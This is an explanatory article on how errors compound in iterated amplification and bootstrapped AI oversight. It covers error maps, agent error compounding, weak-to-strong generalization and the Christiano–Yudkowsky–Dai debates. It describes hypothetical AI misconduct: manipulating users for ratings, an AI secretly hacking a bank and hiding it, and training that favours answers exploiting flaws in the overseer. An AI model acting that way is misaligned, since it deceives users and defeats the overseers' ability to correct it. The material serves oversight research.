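# Error accumulation in iterated amplification and bootstrapped oversight

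## What is bootstrapped oversight, and where does error enter?

Bootstrapped oversight is any procedure for training AI systems in which models from earlier rounds help to supervise later rounds. Every machine-learning system needs a training signal that indicates how well it is doing, such as the score in a game, the right label for a picture, or a person's verdict on an answer. The overseer is whatever produces that signal in a given round. When the overseer is partly a model, its mistakes can pass into the next model, which then helps to oversee the one after. Over many rounds, the mistakes may die out or accumulate, and this determines whether a small amount of human judgement can be extended to tasks that no human can judge directly.

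People accept the risk because some tasks have no better overseer. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can reliably evaluate a national economic policy or the security of a large computer network. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes such tasks as "beyond human scale". A single person can't perform them, or make sense of enough of the data to judge a system that does. People could wait for results, but evidence about the long-term health of a transit system takes about ten years to arrive. The usual alternative is a proxy that people can measure quickly, such as user satisfaction. Optimising hard for a proxy can go badly wrong, for instance when a system learns to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

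### One round of iterated amplification

Paul Christiano's iterated amplification scheme builds the missing signal from smaller judgements that a person can make. It alternates between two steps. Amplification combines many calls to the current model, usually under a human's direction, into a system that is slower but more capable than the model alone. Distillation trains a single fast model to reproduce the slower system's behaviour. The new model then replaces the old one in the next amplification step.

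Suppose a city must choose between two transit designs, A and B (the 2018 paper uses a similar case), and suppose the current model copes with questions about a single aspect of a design but gives poor verdicts on whole designs. One round goes like this:

1. The human splits the question. Which design is more useful to riders? Which costs less? What could go wrong with each?
2. Separate copies of the current model answer. Design A would carry more riders, B is a fifth cheaper, and A needs a river tunnel that may open years late.
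3. The human weighs ridership against cost and delay, and picks B.
4. The question and the final answer, "B", go into a training set with thousands of other pairs made the same way. The sub-questions stay out of it.
5. Training produces a model that answers such questions in one go.

In the next round, the human can use this better model to tackle a larger question, such as how to plan transport for the whole region, of which comparing two designs is only one part.

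No one supplies a measure of what makes a design good at any point in this process. The human's idea of a good design is expressed only in how they split the question and weigh the answers, and the hope is that the model learns these values along with the skill. The amplified system doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy, the next model still has something to learn from.

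There are several related schemes. In recursive reward modelling, people use earlier models to help evaluate the next one, and their evaluations serve as that model's reward. In self-rewarding training, a language model scores its own outputs and trains on the ones it scored highly. Nested oversight arranges overseers in a chain, each checking a system stronger than itself.

### The 2018 experiments

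The first test of the idea used five toy problems and no actual human, limits that OpenAI acknowledged in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), its announcement of the paper. The problems included finding the shortest path through a graph, working out the value of a variable at the end of a long chain of assignments, and repeatedly applying a permutation (a reshuffling of up to 64 items). The human's stand-in was a hand-written algorithm that could only split each problem into parts.

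The permutation task shows the mechanism best. To find where an item lands after 32 reshuffles, the algorithm queries the model for its position after 16, then for where an item starting at that position lands after another 16. The second answer becomes the training target for the 32-reshuffle question. The algorithm can answer questions about two or three reshuffles without the model, so the model learns those first, then the questions built on them, and so on up to 63 reshuffles.

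The amplification system never received an external reward or the correct answer to a full question. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, also trains a fast network to imitate a slower search, but it can use the rules of the game to determine who won. The amplification system did get some outside evidence, meaning information that the loop had not produced. It always got correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where one reshuffle sends one item, directly from the problem data. In the shortest-path task, the algorithm also checked whether a proposed first step was next to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it was not. Few messy real-world questions allow such a check.

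Under these conditions, the loop learned all five tasks nearly as fast as ordinary training on the true answers, using roughly twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. So the loop can be stable even though its training target keeps changing. As the paper points out, the experiments don't address whether people can split interesting real questions.

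Two details in the paper's appendix matter more for error than its main result. The trained model was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was also slightly less accurate at each level than the model was at the level below, because a deeper question needs several correct sub-answers. Each level therefore lost a little accuracy when the system combined sub-answers, and a little more when the model was trained to imitate it.

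### Where error enters

The human can answer even a small question wrongly, or leave something out when splitting a question into parts. OpenAI gives the example of defending a network, which a person might divide into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and interactions between the two. Someone who forgets the interactions will reach a wrong conclusion even with correct answers to the first two parts.

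The sub-answers come from the current model and carry its mistakes. Combining them requires value judgements, which can also introduce error. To save effort, the 2018 system used a second model to imitate the splitting and combining, which added another source of error. Training adds more, because the distilled model copies imperfectly and may do worse on kinds of sub-question that were rare in the training set.

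Whether an error repeats matters at least as much. Random error varies between runs or copies, so averaging or voting can remove it. Systematic error recurs on the same inputs in the same direction, and repetition doesn't reveal it. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that answered a competition problem about a stick repeatedly broken in half eleven times. The correct answer, 63/256, came up twice, but 1/10, the product of a flawed averaging argument, came up three times, so the most frequent answer was wrong. They also drew 64 answers per question from a small model on one 2026 mathematics competition and found six questions where the most common answer was wrong. About 67% of the model's answers were right across the whole competition, but under 6% were right on those six questions, where drawing more samples would hardly have helped.

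A wrong answer, such as a miscount of riders, is also different from a wrong aim. A model that tells planners what they would like to hear has a wrong aim, even if it gets every checkable fact right. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied how such dispositions pass from one generation of models to the next. They gave a model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism, then trained the next model on its outputs, and repeated the process.

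When every generation started afresh from the original model, with only the text carried over, the trait usually held steady or faded. It grew markedly in 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents. Growth was also fragile. In one setting, the optimism trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples but collapsed when they used 26. Traits grew reliably when the weights carried over from one generation to the next and each generation was trained to prefer its predecessor's outputs to the original model's. These traits were open and easily recognised, and another language model scored them, so the finding that traits usually held steady or faded may not extend to an aim that a model's outputs rarely show. Still, the result suggests that an aim can change differently from the error rate, even in the same loop.

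### A map from one round to the next

For wrong answers, a little mathematics covers a lot of ground. Let *e* be the share of questions the system gets wrong after one round, and *e′* the share after the next. The simplest rule connecting them is a straight line:

*e′ = λe + δ*

The factor λ (lambda) measures how much of the existing error a round passes on. It can exceed 1, since one bad sub-answer may spoil several answers that depend on it. The term δ (delta) is the new error that a round adds, regardless of how much error it started with.

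A fixed point is a state that the loop reproduces once it gets there. Setting *e′* equal to *e* gives a fixed point at δ/(1−λ), and each round multiplies the distance from it by λ. If λ is between 0 and 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, the fixed point is 4%. A system that starts with 20% error goes to 12%, 8%, 6%, 5% and on towards 4%. A system that starts with 1% error gets worse, going to 2.5%, then 3.25%, and also approaches 4%, so in such a loop a lower starting error helps only temporarily.

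With λ = 1 and a positive δ, error rises by δ every round. With λ above 1, the growth accelerates. For example, with λ = 1.5 and δ = 0.01, a system that starts at 2% error goes to 4%, 7%, 11.5%, 18%, 28%, 44% and 66%, and after eight rounds nearly everything is wrong. The linear model lets error grow without limit, but an error rate can't exceed 100%, so the model must fail somewhere before that.

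Language models that revise their own answers follow the first pattern fairly well. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model accuracy with only two quantities, the chance that a right answer survives a revision and the chance that a wrong one gets repaired. In the notation above, δ is the chance that a revision spoils a right answer, and λ is the survival chance minus the repair chance. If 95% of right answers survive and 15% of wrong ones get repaired, then δ is 0.05, λ is 0.8, and error settles at 25%, five times δ. The researchers measured both chances in a single revision, and the predicted curves closely matched five rounds of revision across eight models. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

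That was repeated revision with no training in between. Wu and colleagues combine revision with training in what they describe as an "amplify-then-distill loop". The model re-solves a problem with its previous solution in view, and is then trained on the improved solutions. They prove that if the training copies perfectly, *n* rounds make the model's first attempt as good as the original model's attempt number *n* + 1. This training reaches the limit sooner, but the original model still sets the limit. They measured that limit at about 65% accuracy for one model on two competitions, and the trained model scored about 67% after ten further revisions. With so few questions, the difference is too small to tell whether the limit moved.

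The straight line also explains how the same procedure can help a weak system and harm a strong one, since error falls when it starts above the fixed point and rises when it starts below. Reitich (2026) gives break-even rates in *Correction and Corruption*. A procedure that spoils 1% of right answers must repair 3% of wrong ones if the system is 75% accurate, and 19% if it is 95% accurate. In one of his experiments, Llama 3.2 re-solved 500 arithmetic problems after reading solutions by Mistral, a much weaker model on these problems. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones, which doubled its error from 16% to 33%. If the repair and spoiling rates stayed the same in further rounds, error would settle near 41%.

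The two rates might not stay constant. Reitich found that reordering the candidate answers shown to a model changed both rates, and he warns against treating them as fixed properties of a model. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports four rounds in which one model criticised another's reasoning. Accuracy fell at least once in nine of the eleven set-ups, whereas a straight line with λ between 0 and 1 can only move accuracy in one direction. Some of this is probably noise, because a single question on one of the two benchmarks is worth more than three points. But one cause the paper suggests is that criticism becomes uninformative once the reasoning is nearly right, which would mean that the rates depend on the error itself.

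In that case the map is a curve, and it can have more than one fixed point. Suppose the overseer consists mostly of the current model, so that it misses more mistakes when the model is worse. A simple way to write this is to let λ grow with the error, as 2*e*, and to set δ at 0.08:

*e′ = 2e² + 0.08*

Both 10% and 40% are now fixed points. A loop that starts at 35% error goes to 32.5%, 29%, 25%, 20%, 16% and on down to 10%. A loop that starts at 45% goes to 48.5%, 55%, 69% and then the ceiling. Errors near 10% move toward it because the curve's slope there is below 1. At 40% the slope is 1.6, so any small departure grows. Every starting error below 40% is in the 10% fixed point's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it.

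With a curve like this, the quality of the first human judgements has a permanent effect, unlike in the shrinking straight-line case. Finding the threshold, or telling which side of it a loop is on, requires an estimate of *e*. This was easy to get in the 2018 experiments because the researchers had the true answers, but nobody has them for a task beyond human scale. Disagreement between copies of a model gives some idea of its random error, but copies that share a systematic error will agree with one another.

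## How do errors grow when a task is split among many workers?

Amplification gets its power from splitting a task, and every split gives error more places to enter. Suppose a human divides a question into *N* parts and sends each to a separate worker, meaning a copy of the current model. Each worker is wrong with probability ε (epsilon), and one wrong part makes the final answer wrong. If the workers err independently, all *N* are right with probability (1−ε)^*N*, so the whole fails with probability

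*1 − (1 − ε)^N*

If ten workers are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, and any one error makes the final answer wrong, then the final answer is wrong 9.6% of the time. For *N* workers with a small error rate ε, the final error rate is about *N*ε, so λ, the factor by which a round multiplies existing error, is about ten here.

Distillation then turns this team into a single worker, and ten such workers form the next round's team. Even if the copying is perfect, error rises from 9.6% to 63% in the second round and passes 99.99% in the third. A lower initial error rate only delays this. Starting from one error in a million, the failure rate reaches 1% in the fourth round, 9.5% in the fifth, 63% in the sixth and nearly 100% in the seventh. Making the initial error rate a thousand times lower still adds only three rounds. Zero error is a fixed point of the map, but the slope there is *N*,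 so any nonzero error grows.

Christiano wrote in 2016 that repeated amplification could push the chance of failure towards 1 even if it began exponentially small. He concluded that the scheme also needs reliability amplification, which combines several copies of an agent so that the result fails less often than a single copy.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies when every part of a task must be right and nobody corrects mistakes. Many tasks can succeed despite some errors. In the transit example, if design B is actually 25% cheaper but a worker reports that it is 20% cheaper, the human still picks B.

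How fast errors compound also depends on whether the workers' errors are independent. Suppose all ten workers fail on the same one task in a hundred and succeed on the rest. Each worker is still wrong 1% of the time, but the whole also fails only 1% of the time. Correlated errors make voting less effective at removing error, but they slow this kind of compounding.

The same arithmetic applies when one model takes *N* steps in a row, and most measurements come from such sequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also accounts for recovery by modeling a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability *q*, while a contaminated run returns to clean with probability *r* and fails permanently with probability *b*.

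With the paper's illustrative values of 3% for *q* and 5% for *b*, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps if nothing is repaired. Survival rises to 44% if *r* is 10% and to 77% if *r* is 50%. Under the original formula, where a single error ends the run, fewer than 5% would survive.

In two studies, models usually failed to recover from their mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on multi-step tasks that required software tools. The model later repaired about 19% of its wrong steps, and it repaired all of them in only 14% of the runs that contained an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that 69.5% of runs that contained a mistake failed to solve the task. In both studies, language models judged where the mistakes were.

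### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

The error rate may also change during a run. *Locating Hidden Failures* found that in software engineering tasks, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

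These figures don't show that one mistake causes the next. A hard task produces mistakes throughout, and the end of a task may be harder than the beginning.

In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% success on tasks about four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes this gap to the fact that a model tends to persist in an error once it has made one. But the formula already counts a run as failed after one bad segment, so persisting in the error can't push success below the prediction. Either the later segments are harder even for runs that have gone well, or small errors that don't cause failure in a short task do cause it in a long one.

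To separate these causes, researchers have to plant mistakes deliberately. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a whole number between −99 and 99. Every turn, the model received a word and had to add that word's value to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong, so an old mistake didn't count twice.

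When they answered without reasoning first, all but the two smallest models had near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones to control the share of errors in the history, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose.

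Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and after a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. Larger models are better at continuing text, which may be why using a larger model didn't fix the problem.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were the one exception. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models more to get the task right than to continue the text. The set-up also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers.

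Other remedies worked less well. Some models did better at first when prompted to recheck their totals, but the extra text filled their context sooner. Deleting old turns helped more, but it suits only tasks like this one, where the model needs only the latest total.

The exception for reasoning models is probably narrower than it looks. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models a wrong attempt at a problem, asked them to check it, and then had them solve the problem. On ten hard questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% to 41% when it was shown the wrong attempt. GPT-5's fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, but it lost about six points on the following year's questions.

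Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. On a number puzzle where the researchers could compare solutions step by step, the new solutions stayed close in structure to the wrong ones.

The results may differ because a model doing the running-total task can ignore its old answers and work on the new turn. In Cheng and colleagues' task, the model is instructed to examine the mistake, which is an attempt at the same problem it has to solve.

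Splitting a task among separate workers gives some protection against all this, because a worker that sees only its own sub-question can't pick up another worker's mistakes. But whoever combines the answers has to read them all, and a model that does this is in much the same position as the models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

When one mistake makes others more likely, runs tend to either stay clean or go badly wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, describes this pattern and treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful baseline, though nobody has confirmed it as a law. It also notes that researchers can't yet reliably predict which runs will go wrong.

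### How far apart can the checks be?

If errors compound between checks, the formula can be turned round to say how many steps a system may take before somebody should look. Let *p* be the chance that a step is right and τ (tau) the chance of a flawless stretch that people are willing to accept. A stretch of *L* steps is flawless with probability *p^L*, and setting this to at least τ and taking logarithms gives the rule in Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *The Ineliminable Anchor*:

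*L ≤ ln τ / ln p*

With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this gives 13.5, so the longest stretch is 13 steps. If people want 90% of stretches to be flawless, the longest is two steps. Sinha and colleagues use the same relation to argue, more hopefully, that seemingly tiny gains in accuracy can matter a lot. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the longest stretch at τ = 0.5 from 68 steps to 692.

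The rule holds even if the steps aren't independent, provided that each stretch starts from a correct state and each step is right with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps in the stretch were right. A step that does irreversible damage can't count as right. Someone has to measure *p* in the actual deployment, since 0.95 is only an illustration.

The condition on *p* concerns only stretches that have gone well so far, so self-conditioning doesn't violate it. A drop in accuracy from length alone does violate it, and so might a check that corrects the current state but leaves old mistakes in the context. A wrong attempt did harm even when Cheng and colleagues labelled it as wrong, so a check should probably delete failed attempts as well as correct them.

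The target τ applies to one stretch, before any correction. Over a whole task, reliability also depends heavily on the quality of the checks. Li and colleagues consider a task of 100 steps with eight checks, at most 13 steps apart, each of which repairs a faulty state 99% of the time. The chance that at least one check lets a fault through is at most 3.8%. If the checks repaired only 90% of faulty states, that bound would rise to 33%.

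The bound for a single check at the end is smaller, about 1%, but it assumes that the checker can repair a faulty run of 100 steps as reliably as one of 13, and the 3.8% includes faults that a later check might still repair. Li and colleagues also prove that a system's own records aren't always enough to tell whether it has drifted from its goal. When they aren't, a check needs outside evidence.

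### Errors that no single part contains

The errors described so far all began with a wrong part, but the whole can also fail when every part is correct. In OpenAI's example, the interactions between servers and routers are forgotten.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected more broadly to Christiano's scheme in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI published in 2018 with Christiano's replies. He argued that a system built from aligned parts, each trying to do what people want, is not necessarily aligned itself.

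Yudkowsky compares this arrangement to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Searle concluded that since the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system doesn't either. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand what the man doesn't, and he sees this as the problem, because a man who can't read the messages has no way to make them express his own wishes.

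According to Yudkowsky, people's good intentions only affect what they understand. Christiano had described to him in conversation workers who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of whom sees the whole task. Yudkowsky asked how such workers, who start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra within the day, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced calculus-based method for training neural networks. The only way he could see was for them to blindly execute a program that was smarter than they were, in which case their good intentions would not affect the program's purpose.

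Christiano agreed that alignment doesn't automatically pass from parts to whole. His argument rests instead on the premise that a system becomes misaligned because some process inside it optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He conceded that the scheme is "back to square one" if the workers end up running a harmful optimisation process they don't understand. He thought the disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be divided into pieces that people understand, and he proposed to settle it by experiment.

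Yudkowsky also compared the scheme with programs that play Go. AlphaGo and AlphaZero learn from games with a definite winner. A chain of networks could instead be trained without scoring any games. The first network evaluates moves slightly better the longer it runs, the second is trained to reproduce the first's evaluations after 100 passes, and the third is trained to extend the second. The chain will settle on whatever evaluations the first network would eventually have reached, good or bad. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for an unlimited time, but he expects humans who think for long enough to reach good enough answers.

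Yudkowsky and Christiano also differed over how much copying error the scheme can tolerate. Yudkowsky would not much mind a copy of Christiano that was exactly like him but slightly less intelligent. He would worry far more about a copy that human judges couldn't tell from the original, because it could have any flaw that humans can't detect. Christiano expects the copies to "mess up all over the place", and hopes that more capable overseers with some insight into how the copies work can keep them from optimising for the wrong thing.

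An informative test would need a task that, unlike the toy problems of 2018, nobody knows how to split in advance. It would also need people who can judge whether the workers understood what they were building.

### Inputs on which every worker fails

Extra copies help when failures are rare and random. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a version of himself that has an urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. A large group of such copies is very unlikely to contain two with the urge on the same day, so the rest can outvote the one that has it.

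Some inputs, however, make every copy fail, and Christiano calls these attacks. An argument that persuades one copy of him to sabotage the work will persuade ten copies, so a vote among them won't catch the failure. A worker could also come across such an argument without anyone intending it, while thinking hard about an ordinary question.

Security amplification is Christiano's name for the problem of combining agents into a system that is harder to attack than any one of them. The proposed method is to make each worker's input very small. No worker reads the whole question or argument. Each gets a short message, does a little work on it, and passes short messages on, so a long manipulative argument never reaches any worker in one piece. There are also only so many possible very short messages, so people could hope to study in advance how a worker responds to all of them. Christiano describes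 the result as an "impoverished overseer", one that can answer only the billion most common queries.

Giving each worker only a small input protects the worker better than it protects the system. Enough workers passing messages can carry out any computation, including one that assembles a harmful argument and acts on it while each message looks harmless. This is Yudkowsky's objection again, and it gets stronger as the pieces get smaller and each worker understands less of the whole.

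Wei Dai pointed out another problem in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). People know things they can't put into words. A good translator draws on knowledge that only a full sentence in context will bring out, and a translator who sees one word at a time can't use most of it. Dai thinks the same is true of working out what somebody means and of being corrigible, which he took to mean being helpful to users and keeping them in control. An overseer that sees only fragments will take requests too literally, and it will miss ambiguities because noticing them takes a good command of the language.

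Christiano had accepted that the system loses abilities this way, but he answered that it could relearn them from outside, for example from books or by asking people. Dai objected that if the skill comes from outside anyway, it isn't clear what the amplified system adds to ordinary machine learning. Dai also argued that the original dilemma returns whenever the system learns from a person, since large questions might manipulate that person and small ones don't draw out what the person knows.

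The discussion centered on an example from Dai, in which a user asks an AI to make some money and the AI secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that the user would object. Christiano considers this a failure of competence that a capable system should easily avoid. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it.

William Saunders, who also replied, similarly distinguished a system that tries to bring about bad outcomes from one that causes them by mistake. He thought the scheme needs guarantees only against deliberate harm. He suspected that restricting what the workers see makes those guarantees easier to get but the system less capable, and he wasn't sure that any intermediate level of restriction would be safe and capable enough.

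Saunders suggested that AI researchers could spend a long time preparing instructions that teach the workers to spot ambiguities. Dai replied that workers who follow such instructions on tiny inputs are "human transistors", and asked why not just program the procedure into a computer. Christiano answered that the procedure might be far too slow to run directly, in which case amplification and distillation could provide a fast approximation. He added that people can do more with a small input than any hand-written rule can.

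Dai concluded that he had misread what Christiano meant by corrigible, and Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive. Christiano hopes to find a set of small-input workers that gets better at understanding users as amplification proceeds, without starting to optimise for the wrong thing. He doesn't expect the set to be good at this from the start.

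## Does training on the system's own answers copy errors or remove them?

Distillation trains a model, the student, on the amplified system's answers, some of which are wrong. The arithmetic for teams of ten workers assumed a perfect copy, which would inherit every mistake. But a student learns patterns that fit many examples rather than storing each one, so mistakes that fit no pattern tend to get lost. The student can therefore become more accurate than its labels, the answers it learns from.

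### Random and systematic mistakes in the labels

Suppose an overseer answers yes-or-no questions about transit designs and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. Suppose the questions also fall into types, and all questions of one type have the same right answer. A student trained on the overseer's answers can't predict which ones are wrong, so the best it can do is give the right answer a probability of 90%. If it then always picks the answer it finds most likely, it will be right every time.

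Training on the system's own answers removes errors only if the student sees several examples of each type. With one example per type, the student copies the full 10% error rate. With five, most of the labels are wrong for only 0.9% of types, and with eleven, for 0.03%.

Now suppose the overseer is always right on nine types of case out of ten and always wrong on the tenth. For example, it might never notice that a river tunnel will open late. The labels are still 90% correct, but this time the student learns the mistake as part of the task, and more examples make the student more confident in it.

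The second student would score higher than the first on fresh labels from the same overseer, because it agrees with all of them despite being wrong on a tenth of the questions. The first student is always right but agrees with only 90% of the labels.

The student reproduces even its overseer's random errors if it samples its answers, as language models often do. If the overseer is right 90% of the time, a student that learns to give the right answer a probability of 90% will also be wrong 10% of the time.

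In the straight-line map, λ depends on the share of existing errors that survives distillation. If there are ten workers, their errors are independent, and any one error spoils the result, λ is about ten times that share. Error therefore shrinks only if distillation removes more than 90% of it. If a fifth of the errors are systematic and the student copies them all, λ is about 2 and error grows, even if training removes every random mistake.

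### An experiment with a failing overseer

Richard Möhn tried to measure this in the 2018 system. He wanted to know when amplification and distillation raise the failure rate and when they lower it, and so whether the scheme needs a separate step to restore reliability. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he proposed making the overseer in the existing code fail on purpose and measuring how the overall failure rate changed. He also planned to convert the system from imitation to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores.

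Möhn ran a very small version of the system on easy tasks, with little data and short training times, so that he could find and fix mistakes quickly. One result, which he called encouraging, was that the trained model learned to be more reliable than its overseer.

In the original experiments, the trained model was always less accurate than the system it imitated. This is compatible with Möhn's finding, because the original overseer's mistakes came largely from the model's own wrong sub-answers, which can repeat from one example to the next, while Möhn added failures from outside. If those failures were random, averaging would explain why Möhn's trained model made fewer of them.

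Möhn wrote that such a small experimental set-up yields few insights. His other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his mistakes and misunderstandings.

The project then stopped early. Christiano had funded Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and two grant-makers turned down his applications for more. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn wrote that his results hadn't been clearly good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. He analyzed how to convert the system to reinforcement learning but left no results from a converted system, and his finding is a single observation about imitation on toy tasks.

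### Learning from scores instead of examples

The reinforcement-learning version would have tested a claim by Christiano. If an overseer does something terrible 1% of the time, a model that imitates it faithfully will too. But if the overseer instead scores the model's actions, and its scores are wrong 1% of the time, Christiano argues that the reward changes by only about 0.01, so the model should still avoid very bad actions.

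The arithmetic is simple. Let *r* be the correct score of an action, between 0 and 1, and let *f* be the average score the overseer gives that action when it fails. The expected score is

*0.99r + 0.01f*

The expected score differs from the correct score *r* by at most 0.01. A disastrous action with a correct score of 0 has an expected score of at most 0.01, while an excellent action with a correct score of 1 has an expected score of at least 0.99. A model that maximises its expected score will choose the excellent action, so it removes an error that an imitator would have copied. In general, the correct score of the action it chooses is at most about 0.01 below that of the best available action.

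However, Christiano added that real reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best action, so the trained model may keep some chance of making a bad decision. Repeated amplification could then make that chance too large.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer fails 1% of the time on every action. An overseer could instead score 99% of possible answers correctly and always give the top score to the other 1%, all of which are bad. Its average error over all answers would still be at most 0.01, but its error on that 1% could be as large as 1.

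Training for a high score favours bad answers that outscore honest ones. Suppose 1% of a system's answers are bad, and the system draws several at random and keeps the one with the highest score. With ten draws, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one answer is bad. With 100 draws the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. If a bad answer is drawn and outscores the honest ones, the system will keep a bad answer.

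Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times, so answers that began as 1% of the possibilities can end up as almost all of the model's output. An imitator is safer here because it learns from the overseer's answers and never searches for answers the overseer would misjudge.

A reader puzzled by Christiano's preference for reinforcement learning pointed out that a standard algorithm with enough computing power would train the model to exploit any security hole in the evaluation. Christiano hoped to close such holes mainly with security amplification, which gives each worker a very small input. He was also hopeful because the overseer could be smarter than the agent attacking it and could see some of the agent's reasoning.

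The reader replied that there may be no attacker to catch. A model might follow a line of thought about an unrelated topic that happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation and get a high score. Training then makes that line of thought more common. An overseer that read the model's reasoning would find no plan to deceive it, because the pressure to exploit the flaw comes from the training process.

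Rewards filter out failures that are unrelated to the model's behavior, but they can multiply failures that depend on it. Failures that depend on the model's behavior are hard to avoid in a bootstrapped loop because the overseer is partly a model that makes systematic mistakes.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In iterated amplification, the overseer is supposed to be more capable than the model it trains. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied the opposite case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. They used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the future system.

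First they trained the small model on correct labels for a task, and had it label new examples. Then they trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which showed how well it could have done. They reported the share of the gap that the student recovered:

*(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)*

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same large model trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that copied its teacher exactly would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

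The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of training through intermediate sizes |
|---|---|---|
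| 22 sets of language questions, such as common sense and ethics | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Clear improvement, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | None |

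The last column comes from an experiment that resembles bootstrapped oversight more closely. Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest, instead of training the largest directly on the smallest model's labels. Each model labelled new examples to train the next larger one.

On chess, a student much larger than its teacher had performed barely better than the teacher, and increasing the size in three smaller steps fixed much of that. In preliminary experiments on the other tasks, the recovered share didn't fall as the jump in size grew, so there was less to gain from smaller steps.

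Over three steps, errors didn't build up enough to cancel the gains. But each new student was a larger model that had learned more from pretraining, and the weak labels mainly helped it apply what it knew. A loop that keeps retraining a model of the same size doesn't get new knowledge from pretraining at each step, so in iterated amplification the improvement has to come from the amplified system.

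Much of the students' knowledge may also have come from text in which people discussed the same kinds of questions. To check this, the researchers used an older image classifier to label photographs for newer vision models that had been pretrained without labels. The teacher was right 56.6% of the time, while the two students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, closing 58% and 42% of their respective gaps. So the effect doesn't depend on having seen the answers before.

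The task with the worst results, predicting people's preferences, is the most worrying for oversight. Companies use models that predict preferences to supply the reward when they train chatbots, so these models' errors become part of another model's training signal. Training a chatbot to maximise that reward can also push it towards the 1% of cases where the preference model fails.

### When does the student copy its teacher?

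The students in these experiments did copy some mistakes. They often agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were right, which would be impossible if they agreed only on correct answers. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell during the first pass through the data as it began to learn the teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak required correct labels.

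More data averages out random mistakes, but it also gives the student more chances to learn systematic ones. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its teacher's labels would copy the teacher perfectly and so be no more accurate.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. For a large model, a small model's mistakes may amount to arbitrary exceptions, which are hard to learn from limited data. Students trained on artificial labels with other kinds of error also did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

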